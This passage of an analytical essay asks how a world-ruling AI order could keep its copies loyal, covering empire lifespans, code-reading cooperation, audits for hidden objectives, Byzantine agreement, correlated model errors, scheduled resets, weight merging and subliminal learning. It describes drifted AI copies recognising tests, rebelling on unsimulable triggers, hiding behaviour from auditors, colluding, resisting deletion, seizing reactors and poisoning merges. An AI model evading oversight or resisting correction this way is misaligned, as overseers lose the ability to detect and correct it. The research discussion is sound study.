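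Slow messages made it much harder for human rulers to hold empires together. Taagepera links the sudden growth of empires around 600 BC to better ways of governing at a distance, including Persia's message relay stations. The telegraph later helped hold even larger empires together. Yet he found no change in how long large states lasted. Perhaps rulers used faster messages to take more land, until the edges were as hard to control as before. An AI could send a signal anywhere on Earth in a fraction of a second, but it would face long delays again if it spread to other stars.

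### New ideas and changing conditions

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that new technology often changes values by giving some groups an advantage over others. Its examples are farming, which favoured hierarchy over equality by bringing larger groups of people together, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread. According to the paper, this effect should end once people or AIs have invented every major technology, and even before then, no invention is likely to help a powerless group overtake a coalition that already dominates the world and has as many aligned AI systems as it wants.

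This argument is about rivals that start out weak, but a new idea could also take hold inside the dominant coalition, as Protestantism did among German princes who already had lands and soldiers. An AI order would be at risk if the copies running one region changed their views because of an argument or discovery and the others did not. To prevent this, it could restrict what its copies read or stop doing research, but it would then be less prepared for unforeseen changes in its surroundings.

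### What the history can settle

Tivy treats the behaviour of human armies, cities and agencies as evidence about any large power, including a superintelligent one. *AGI and Lock-in* reviews past causes of instability and argues that they are not strong evidence against future stability, because AI could remove many of them. It does not claim its list of causes is complete.

The data aren't enough to tell which of these views is right. Every empire in the samples had mortal rulers and human soldiers, and none governed the whole world. To find out how much a cause matters, researchers need cases with it and cases without it, so they can't use these samples to estimate how long an order of digital minds would last.

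We can learn more from history about causes that varied between empires, such as whether governors kept their own taxes or how often officials moved. But the life-span studies did not compare empires on these points. Ciliberti suggests that large empires are more likely to fall to a rare outside shock, such as an invasion or a climate crisis, than to anything gradual. He infers this from how their size changed over time, without comparing the recorded causes of each collapse. He also repeats the historian Susan Reynolds's warning that the word "empire" covers states with little in common, such as the Roman, British and Mongol ones. An AI order would have even less in common with them.

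Suppose that human weaknesses accounted for 99 percent of the risk in Ciliberti's data and that an AI order had none of them. The remaining risk would be one in 29,800 a year, so the order would last about 30,000 years on average. That is a hundred times longer than the average empire, but far short of the millions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* calls feasible. The true share could be higher or lower, and an AI order would also have new risks. For example, if it had a thousand governors with identical minds, the same trick might fool all of them at once.

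Calendar years may not be the right unit for comparing how long an AI order and a human empire would last. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that AI will speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts of power. If events in an AI order moved a hundred times faster than in human history, the equivalent of the average empire's 298 years would pass in about three. If the victor instead stopped all progress, it might see less change in a thousand years than Rome saw in fifty.

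## How AI systems could verify each other's goals

A central AI could check a subordinate's goals by reading every number in its network, testing copies of it in simulated crises, and comparing it with a saved copy of its original state. If these checks worked, the central AI could find a subordinate whose goals had drifted before that subordinate was strong enough to resist correction. A Roman emperor couldn't inspect a general's mind this way, so he often learned of disloyalty only after the army had changed sides.

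### Four claims to check

The easiest claim to check is that two systems have the same weights. A *hash* is a short string of digits that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and with a good formula nobody can find two files with the same hash. Two copies with a trillion 16-bit weights each can therefore compare 32 bytes instead of two terabytes. A dishonest system might have memorised the right hash, so the checker can send a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number and the weights together, which only a system with access to the weights can compute.

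Checking that a copy is running the program it declared is harder than checking the program's hash. The copy could keep the declared weights on a disk, use them to answer every question about hashes, and make its decisions with a different network. To rule this out, the checker has to control the hardware or repeat some of the work. The copy could record its inputs and random choices, for instance, so that the checker could rerun a sample of its decisions with the declared weights. If the copy used another program for 1 percent of its decisions, a random sample of 300 would catch it about 95 percent of the time. If it used the other program for only one decision in a million, which might be enough to launch a missile, the same sample would catch it about 0.03 percent of the time.

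Checking that a changed system has kept its goal is even harder. Comparing hashes doesn't help, because any learning that alters the weights also alters the hash. A copy that has run Oregon's power grid for ten years would fail the comparison whether it had turned against the centre or only learned which transformers overheat.

The hardest claim to verify is that no hidden copy exists elsewhere. A two-terabyte copy fits on a pocket-sized disk, and inspecting the known copies can't reveal an unknown one. But a stored copy can't act until someone runs it, which takes chips and electricity. A victorious AI could count chips and measure power use, at least where it didn't have to rely on a disloyal province's own figures.

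### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have worked out what two systems could achieve if each could read the other's program and be sure that it was the one running. Suppose the copies in charge of Oregon and Virginia have come to care only about their own provinces. Each starts with one unit of benefit and can share its spare power or hoard it. Sharing costs the giver one unit and gives the receiver two. Oregon's result comes first in each pair:

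| | Virginia shares | Virginia hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Oregon shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Oregon hoards** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Virginia does, Oregon gets one more unit by hoarding, and the same is true for Virginia. So both hoard and get 1, although each would get 2 if neither hoarded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is "one-shot" if they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

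*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose Virginia and Oregon both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to mine, share; otherwise, hoard." Both then share and get 2. If Virginia switched to any other program, Oregon's would hoard, and Virginia would get at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always hoard are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

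Tennenholtz proved a similar result for any game with any number of players. Programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

Cooperation is fragile if it requires two programs' code to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. Copies that learned by changing their weights would be the most likely to need this method, but it would fail for them because they would stop matching almost at once.

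Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a more flexible program called FairBot, which shares if it can prove that the other program will share with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so one might expect them to hoard as readily as share. But Löb's theorem, which made it hard for an agent to approve its successor, here guarantees that they share:

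1. If there is a proof that both programs share, each FairBot will find it and share.
2. The formal system that the programs use can itself prove this, because it follows from their code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if there is a proof that both share, then both share" also proves that both share.
4. Each FairBot finds that proof and shares.

FairBot never shares with a program that hoards against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. However, it shares with a program that always shares, even though it could get 3 by hoarding. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would hoard against one that always hoards. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*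 (2022) reports that proof-based programs are compatible with one another, so two provinces would not need to choose the same one.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that each side can trust the code it reads. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer reads and runs both programs, but if Virginia had its own computers, it could publish FairBot's code and run something else. The second is that the code is clear enough to prove things about. Anyone with access can read a neural network's weights, but nobody knows how to prove what a large network will do. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial and warn that the computations might be intractably long.

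In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have only partial information about each other, given as a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common.

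Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. A victorious AI would have the same problem, since making its provinces transparent to one another would help them conspire against the centre as well as keep the peace.

A proof that Virginia will share its power also doesn't show what Virginia wants. It could support a treaty between provinces whose goals already differ, but a centre that wants to know whether a copy's goals have drifted has to examine them in other ways.

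### Testing a copy that has changed

To judge whether a goal has changed, the centre needs something to compare it with. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an institution that stores the AI system it first trained to enforce its constitution, then reloads it later to check whether the systems now doing the work have kept their original goals. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means. A victor that could not put its goal into words could still ask a stored copy of its original self to judge particular cases.

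The reloaded original would know nothing that had happened since, and whoever briefed it could influence its judgment. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting many copies, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. If their conclusions depend on the order, something besides the goal is affecting them. It is also a warning sign if the original firmly rejects an accurate summary of what the changed system plans to do. But the original can be wrong too, for example if it objects to melting down a steelworks because it doesn't know about the microscopic factories that will replace the plant.

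The centre can also test behaviour in simulations. It could copy the governor of a missile plant and place the copy in an invented crisis, in which the centre stops sending messages and a neighbouring province proposes an alliance. A loyal governor should refuse and report the offer. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends testing high-stakes situations most often, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to ones that need more if early results or other information give reason for suspicion.

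Such tests are less informative if the system can recognise them. Language models increasingly recognise tests, and a disloyal governor that knew it was in a simulation could behave well until the test ended. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the testers would usually be at least as capable as the tested system, so they would notice any clue that gave the test away and could design tests that left the system unsure whether the situation was real. This argument is theoretical, and it fails if the tested system is better at spotting clues than the testers are at removing them.

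There are also situations that testers can't simulate. Suppose a copy plans to rebel when it sees the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who can't factor the number can't produce the signal. A long career is also hard to simulate, because reproducing ten years of experience may take as much computing power as the original ten years did. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system whenever it meets an input that it could recognise as impossible to simulate. The supervisors would also have to recognise such inputs and stop the system in time.

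Reading a system's internal computations could fill some of these gaps. If the governor refuses the alliance, the centre could look for the reason. Signs that the governor was trying to work out whether it was being tested would be suspicious, even if it gave the right answer. With good enough tools, the centre could alter the governor's beliefs so that it was sure the crisis was real, then see what it did. The centre could also search directly for goals and intentions, with many analysts each studying a small part of the network.

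Splitting up the analysis would also protect the analysts from whatever argument had turned the governor against the centre. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests monitoring only the parts of the network that would show that a goal had changed, but not why.

Less-exposed copies could supervise the governor in much the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of an AI researcher that spends a long time on a problem, while copies that spend much less time on it must approve each new idea or design. The copies might not understand every step, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic. But the less a supervisor learns about the work, the easier it is for the researcher to hide something in it.

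### Loyalty to one interpreter

Checking all of a governor's values is a large task, especially if the victor's goal is complicated. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a simpler alternative, in which a central interpreter decides what the goal requires. The checkers then ask only whether each governor can roughly predict the interpreter's decisions and is motivated to follow them. They can test the governor's predictions against the interpreter's actual answers.

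A governor that wants to follow the interpreter can also ask it about a new case instead of relying on its own judgment. If the governors of Oregon and Virginia disagree over whether a microscopic machine counts as a factory, but both follow the interpreter, its ruling settles the dispute, even if the question has no correct answer.

The obvious weakness is that everything depends on the interpreter. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling. A disagreement they can't settle could threaten unity, because each interpreter could then have provinces that considered it the rightful authority.

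### How well auditors find hidden behaviour today

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. Three of the four human teams that examined the model found it. AI auditors can repeat such an experiment many times.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit this when asked. The auditor, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

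| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| Changing the network's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool made things worse because it often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. Other tools that used the network's internals helped on some models. On the easiest group, internal tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone.

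The results depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The models that were hardest to audit had learned it from sample conversations, then been trained further with rewards for concealment and penalties for confession. The auditor's average success rate on these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A governor that became disloyal through experience and learned to hide it through repeated inspections might resemble these models more than the easier ones.

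Some models had a hidden tendency to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, while treating everyone else normally. This is especially relevant to a victor because a disloyal governor might likewise behave differently towards the centre. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour. When the auditor made two of these models write the user's messages, the messages came from made-up users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

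A victor might do better or worse than these success rates suggest. A stronger auditor would probably use the tools better, since Haiku did not use the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. A victor could also compare a copy's internal activity with that of its saved original. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), which found that such comparisons revealed the subject of a model's extra training much better than questioning did. But narrow training changes a small part of a network that is fairly easy to interpret, and ten years of varied work might leave a less obvious trace.

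The experiment also didn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an innocent model, because all 56 had something to hide. That rate matters a great deal if disloyalty is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a victor's billion subagents are disloyal, and an audit catches 58 percent of them but wrongly accuses 1 percent of the loyal ones. The audit would flag 580 disloyal subagents and about 10 million loyal ones. The victor could audit the suspects again, but some loyal ones would consistently look guilty to the same auditor.

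### Reaching a verdict when some checkers lie

Several checkers would have to agree before the centre cut off a suspected governor's power, and some of them might be on the governor's side. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how loyal members of a group can agree on a plan when traitors may tell different members different things. In their example, generals can communicate only by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

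If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants will act together. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 really did hear "retreat" and, by the same reasoning, has to obey it. Lieutenant 1 then attacks while Lieutenant 2 retreats, even though both are loyal.

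Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

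In general, *n* systems can tolerate *f* traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

A thousand checkers can tolerate 333 traitors. The original method needs up to about two quadrillion messages for 31 generals with ten traitors, although Lamport and colleagues note that combining messages would reduce this number.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit on how many traitors a group can tolerate. Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat because he can't forge the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face signed messages for a similar reason. But each AI copy needs its own secret key, and a copy started from another's saved state may receive that copy's key as well. A valid signature also only shows that the sender has the key,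 so the sender could still be disloyal.

The checkers can also agree on a wrong verdict. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method can ensure only that all working computers use the same input, even if that input came from a faulty radar. If a disloyal governor deceives every loyal checker, they will all agree to leave it in power.

### When every checker has the same flaw

The 3*f* + 1 rule helps only while the number of failures is limited. If one trick fools every copy, *f* equals *n*, and adding more checkers does not help.

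A shared flaw can be dangerous even if it is uncommon. Suppose seven checkers vote on each suspect, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a disloyal copy. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will miss only 0.27 percent of disloyal copies. Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a trick that fools all seven. Each checker still misses 10 percent, but the majority will miss about 5 percent. Adding more checkers with the same flaw would not bring that below 5 percent.

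Current language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

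Copies of one model have even more in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well small models made rough numerical estimates. On its main set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. Pooling 15 models did not reduce their average bias, whereas it would have cut independent biases by a factor of nearly four.

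Greater capability may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not find a clear difference between models of the same family and others in how similar their errors were. All these experiments measured mistakes about facts, estimates or forecasts. Nobody has shown that models would share blind spots about disloyalty to the same degree, but it would be risky for a victor to assume they wouldn't.

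To reduce the risk of shared blind spots, the victor could train its checkers in different ways. But this might also give them different goals, and a checker with its own goal could protect a disloyal governor. Copies of the victor saved before its first handover would be safer, although they would share any blind spots it had from the start.

The centre could also investigate whenever a single checker objected, instead of waiting for a majority. On the Colombian law test, 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. But this rule would produce more false alarms. If each of seven checkers independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting a loyal copy, about 52 percent of loyal copies would draw at least one objection. A disloyal checker could also accuse loyal governors on purpose, to keep the centre busy or get them removed.

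### Successors that outsmart their examiners

The testers' advantage disappears if the victor builds a successor more capable than they are. The successor might recognise tests they thought were perfect, or propose a plan whose danger they couldn't see. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than the last, then having several testers with more computing time examine each of its decisions. Similarly, a group of weaker chess players with a week for each move might catch a stronger player's tricks. But extra time doesn't help if the new system uses an idea that none of the testers can understand.

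A loyal copy could also mislead its examiners unintentionally. Suppose it designs a new kind of factory that seems to need half as much steel, and supports the design with an argument that relies on a flaw in how all the copies reason. The result isn't what the original would have meant by a factory, but nobody notices. The copy would pass every test of loyalty because it sincerely believes the design serves the goal, and even the reloaded original would accept the argument.

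A victor could make this less likely by having its copies work through the argument again under many different conditions, or by refusing to adopt any design that changed what counted as a factory. The second policy would be safer but would also rule out improvements. The victor would still need a way to tell which arguments to ban.

The order could split if the argument convinced the AIs in some provinces before those in others had heard it. A faction could also exploit the flaw. If an argument persuaded every inspector that a rebellion served the victor's goal, it could also persuade other governors to join.

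## How copies could be reset or merged back together

Inspectors can correct only the drift they find, and an argument that fooled all of them would go undetected. A victorious AI could rely less on inspection by resetting every copy on a schedule, suspected or not. It could also periodically average the copies' weights so that they all shared what each had learned.

### Shulman's short-lived copies

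Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, proposed such a schedule for emulations, which are programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes these steps:

1. Save the state of one emulation.
2. Start copies from the saved state and test their loyalties thoroughly.
3. Start as many fresh copies of the tested state as the work requires.
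4. After a short time, delete them and replace them with fresh copies of the same state.

If copies were regularly reset to a saved state, none would run long enough for its values to change much. Shulman thinks billions of them could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all had the same loyalties, with perhaps one police copy for every other resident. Resets would also protect secrets. Two countries that distrusted each other could exchange inspectors and reset them afterwards, so that neither could use what its inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

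The scheme works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

Shulman thinks several kinds of belief could make a copy accept deletion. Some people think survival depends on psychological similarity. For them, being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before would be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. In a survey of philosophers he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might value a cause above their lives. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, if other copies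 of her carried on her projects.

An AI copy that wants as many factories as possible has no reason to object to deletion if its replacement will build just as many. If its goal has drifted, it does have a reason to object, because the replacement would pursue the old goal. The copies that the centre most needed to reset would therefore be the ones that resisted.

*AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might deserve moral concern too. It also suggests that designers might be able to build AI minds that resets would not harm.

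### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His main objection is that an order of short-lived copies would innovate much less. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds into one with all the adaptations. If the centre keeps only the version that does best on average, that version may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

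Hanson also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain. As the parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. In nature and human societies, strong loyalty has arisen mostly on small scales, within a single brain or a team, and much less within a species or a nation. Human minds already fit well into loyal teams, so Hanson expects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

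Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman describes might not need shared values, because property, contracts and trade could provide them. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing.

Contracts are a weak substitute for a victorious AI, because a copy with its own reactor and weapons could break its contract. Hanson was also arguing about what would succeed in a competitive economy, where inefficient groups lose to better ones. A victor has no rivals, so it could tolerate inefficient copies to keep them loyal. His point about learning still applies, because a victor whose copies lost skills would build fewer factories.

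Shulman's paper contains a partial answer. A copy could first learn what a long job requires, and the centre could then save that copy's state and start short-lived specialists from it. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that experiments could find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a particular skill. But a thousand jobs would mean testing a thousand specialist states, and their goals might differ from the start.

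### How often to reset

A small model shows how the victor might weigh lost learning against drift. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each reset costs K days of work, because the fresh copy has to relearn its job. Drift does no damage just after a reset, but the expected damage per day then grows at a steady rate d. If the centre resets the copy every T days, the average cost per day is

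K/T + dT/2

The first term spreads the cost of relearning over the whole period. The second is the average damage, which starts at zero and reaches dT just before the next reset. The total is lowest at

T = √(2K/d)

With K = 2 days of work and d = 0.01 days of work per day squared, T is 20 days.

| Reset every | Lost to relearning | Lost to drift | Total share of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
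| 10 days | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 days | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 days | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 80 days | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The centre could miss the best interval between resets by a factor of two and lose only another 5 percent of the copy's work. Losses are greater for jobs that take a long time to learn. Even at the best interval, the share of work lost is √(2Kd), where K is the time needed to relearn the job and d is the rate of drift. At the same rate of drift, if a job took 50 days to relearn, all of the copy's work would be lost.

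Notes from the old copy would make relearning faster, but they could also pass on its drift. Similarly, several language models that took over a drifted agent's portfolio continued its mistakes.

The saved state also goes out of date. A copy started from a ten-year-old state would have ten years of changes to catch up on, so K would rise until the centre trained a new state. Each new state is a handover that might change the goal. If it did, later resets would give every copy the changed goal.

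The model assumes that damage builds up gradually and stops at the reset. Drift might instead be sudden, as when a copy encounters an argument that changes its aims. If such a change is equally likely on any day, the expected damage still rises with time since the last reset, and the formula remains roughly right. But if particular events cause the drift, such as a crisis in which the centre stops communicating, the centre should reset copies after those events instead of waiting for the scheduled day.

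Irreversible damage changes the calculation more. A copy that seizes a reactor can refuse the next reset, so it matters most whether a drifted copy has time to prepare before then. Suppose it needs ten days. With a reset every 20 days, about half of the copies that drifted would have time to finish preparing. With a reset every ten days, none would, and the share of work lost would rise only from 20 to 25 percent. If a copy needed just an hour, no practical schedule would stop it, and the centre would have to keep it away from weapons and reactors.

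### Averaging the weights of separate copies

A reset throws away what a copy has learned, whereas a merge tries to keep it. The usual method starts from the weights that the copies had in common, θ₀. It works out how much each copy's weights have changed since then (τ₁, τ₂ and so on) and adds the changes together:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The number λ sets how strongly the changes count. If there are ten copies and λ is one tenth, the result is a plain average.

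Horoi, Thérien and colleagues explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) that models with a common origin tend to stay in the same region of possible weights, where averaging them can still work well. But the merged model often does worse at each job than that job's specialist, though it may do better across all the jobs than any one specialist. Different jobs can require conflicting changes to the weights, and the conflict gets worse with more models and longer separate training. This supports part of Hanson's objection.

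The machine-learning term *client drift* refers to copies' weights moving apart when they train on different data. It need not involve any change in goals. Suppose one number in the weights controls how cautious a copy is. The best value in Oregon is 0 and the best in Virginia is 10, but errors in Oregon cost nine times as much. If the cost of an error grows with its square, a shared value x costs

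9x² + (x − 10)²

The best shared value is 1, which gives a loss of 90. If each copy trains alone until it reaches its own best value, the average of those values is 5, which gives a loss of 250. If the copies average their weights after every small step, they end up near 1. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) describes the same problem in *federated learning*, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages them. Training moves each copy toward the best settings for its own data, and the average of those settings can be far from the best settings for the whole group.

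The gap grows as the copies' data become more different and as the copies train longer between averages, according to *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026). But it may be small in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) started copies at the best shared setting, let each train alone for several steps, and measured how far their average moved. On many realistic datasets, the average barely moved. Individual copies can still differ a great deal in such cases, as long as their changes cancel out.

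### Training one model in distant places

Developers of large language models have a practical reason to study merging copies, because training a single model may take more computers than one site can hold. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for many steps. DiLoCo then combines the changes centrally and gives every site the same new weights. Horoi and colleagues show that this amounts to merging models repeatedly.

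With only a few copies, DiLoCo can match or beat training in which the copies combine their updates at every step. Its results get worse as the number of copies grows or as they train alone for longer. Horoi and colleagues therefore tried a merging method, IsoLoCo, that evens out the strength of the different changes so that a few large ones don't dominate. IsoLoCo consistently beat DiLoCo in tests with up to 128 copies and came much closer to matching training that combines updates at every step. The largest models in these experiments had about a billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

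Copies can be synchronized without becoming identical each time. Full synchronization resets the disagreement between copies to zero. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces it with an exchange that uses fewer resources but only keeps the disagreement low. *AutoLoCo* (2026) lets the time between synchronizations vary during training. A victorious AI might similarly reset its copies more often when they were drifting quickly.

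In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google also let the copies run at different speeds. A central program merges pieces of the weights from whichever copies report in, as long as enough of them do. A copy that stalls catches up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a system of 16 separate copies spent 86 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single tightly linked system. Real training runs on far fewer chips produced models about as good as the standard method's. A victor could likewise let a province's copy keep working while its link was broken, but the copy would continue to diverge until the link was restored.

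### Whether a merge would combine goals

These experiments measured how well a merged model predicts text or does its tasks. In DiLoCo, every copy also trains for the same objective, so merging does not have to reconcile different goals. The results are good evidence that separately trained copies can pool skills, but they do not show that merging copies with different goals would give them a common one.

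Suppose the Oregon copy has come to value a reliable power supply for its own sake, while the Virginia copy values catching resistance groups. Averaging their weights might produce a system that wants both, or one that wants only the goal that had changed the weights more. The merged system might also behave like the Oregon copy whenever the subject is the power supply, so the difference between the copies would remain inside a single set of weights.

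Averaging could also spread a fault. If one copy in a hundred has drifted, a plain average gives every copy one hundredth of its change. That may be too little to matter, but a drifted copy that knew about the merge could make its change a hundred times larger beforehand. The centre could limit how far any one copy may move the average, though this would also limit how much a loyal copy could pass on if it had learned something important.

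Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a similar worry in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined an AI that sends a copy to the other side of the planet to learn something new, then tries to merge it back in. The copy might have changed too much to merge. If it could merge, it might bring hidden goals with it, and Sutton warned that "you can lose your mind this way". He expects such corruption to become a major security problem.

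### Traits that travel in unrelated data

The centre could refuse to merge weights and let copies share only data, after removing anything suspicious. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, *subliminal learning*, that could defeat such a filter. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

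*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same origin learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in a similar way, and so acquires the preference too. A model with a different origin represents concepts differently, so the numbers don't have the same effect on it. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the teacher's shift directly to a model did not make it prefer the animal, and those teachers' students did not learn the preference either.

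The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a lightweight training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak or absent when the added set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It usually also disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student model trained with Qwen's standard instructions named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the same instructions, and in 12.9 percent when tested with none.

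Under favourable conditions, though, a model can pass on more than a taste for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the model before this training. Another teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student's training data contained no names or French, but the student answered in French 23.5 percent of the time for women's names and never for men's.

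No student matched its teacher, and some results appeared only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word rather than from its finished text alone. All the students in these main experiments used LoRA, so the results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about full training.

The French experiment is the most worrying one for a victor. A governor that had drifted might similarly act loyally except after a certain signal, and copies that trained on its routine power-station records could pick up part of that disposition. The victor couldn't detect this by reading the records. The common origin that makes copies easy to merge also makes this transfer possible. A model with a different origin could rewrite the records first, but the victor would then have to trust that model.

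### The restored original as a judge

Copies that can't be reset or safely merged could still accept a common judge. The stored original that serves as a standard in tests could also rule on new or high-stakes questions. In Forethought's version of this idea, its rulings would be decisive. The working copies would keep their experience and their differences, but they would have to follow the rulings.

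If the centre deletes such a judge after each case, the judge, unlike a human court, has no time to build a following or develop interests of its own. But the more history the judge has to absorb for a case, the more chances it has to drift in the same way as the copies it is judging.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if the centre briefs several restored copies differently, as in the tests for drift, some of them could advise on how to brief the others. Everyday decisions wouldn't need this slow process if the working systems could predict its answers. Testers could check these systems most thoroughly on the situations they met most often in their work.

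### What a vote can correct

If the restored copies still disagree after their discussion, they can vote. As with inspectors that share a flaw, a vote can correct random drift but not a bias that affects all of them:

| Chance that each copy judges wrongly | Majority of 11 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | Less than one in a billion |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

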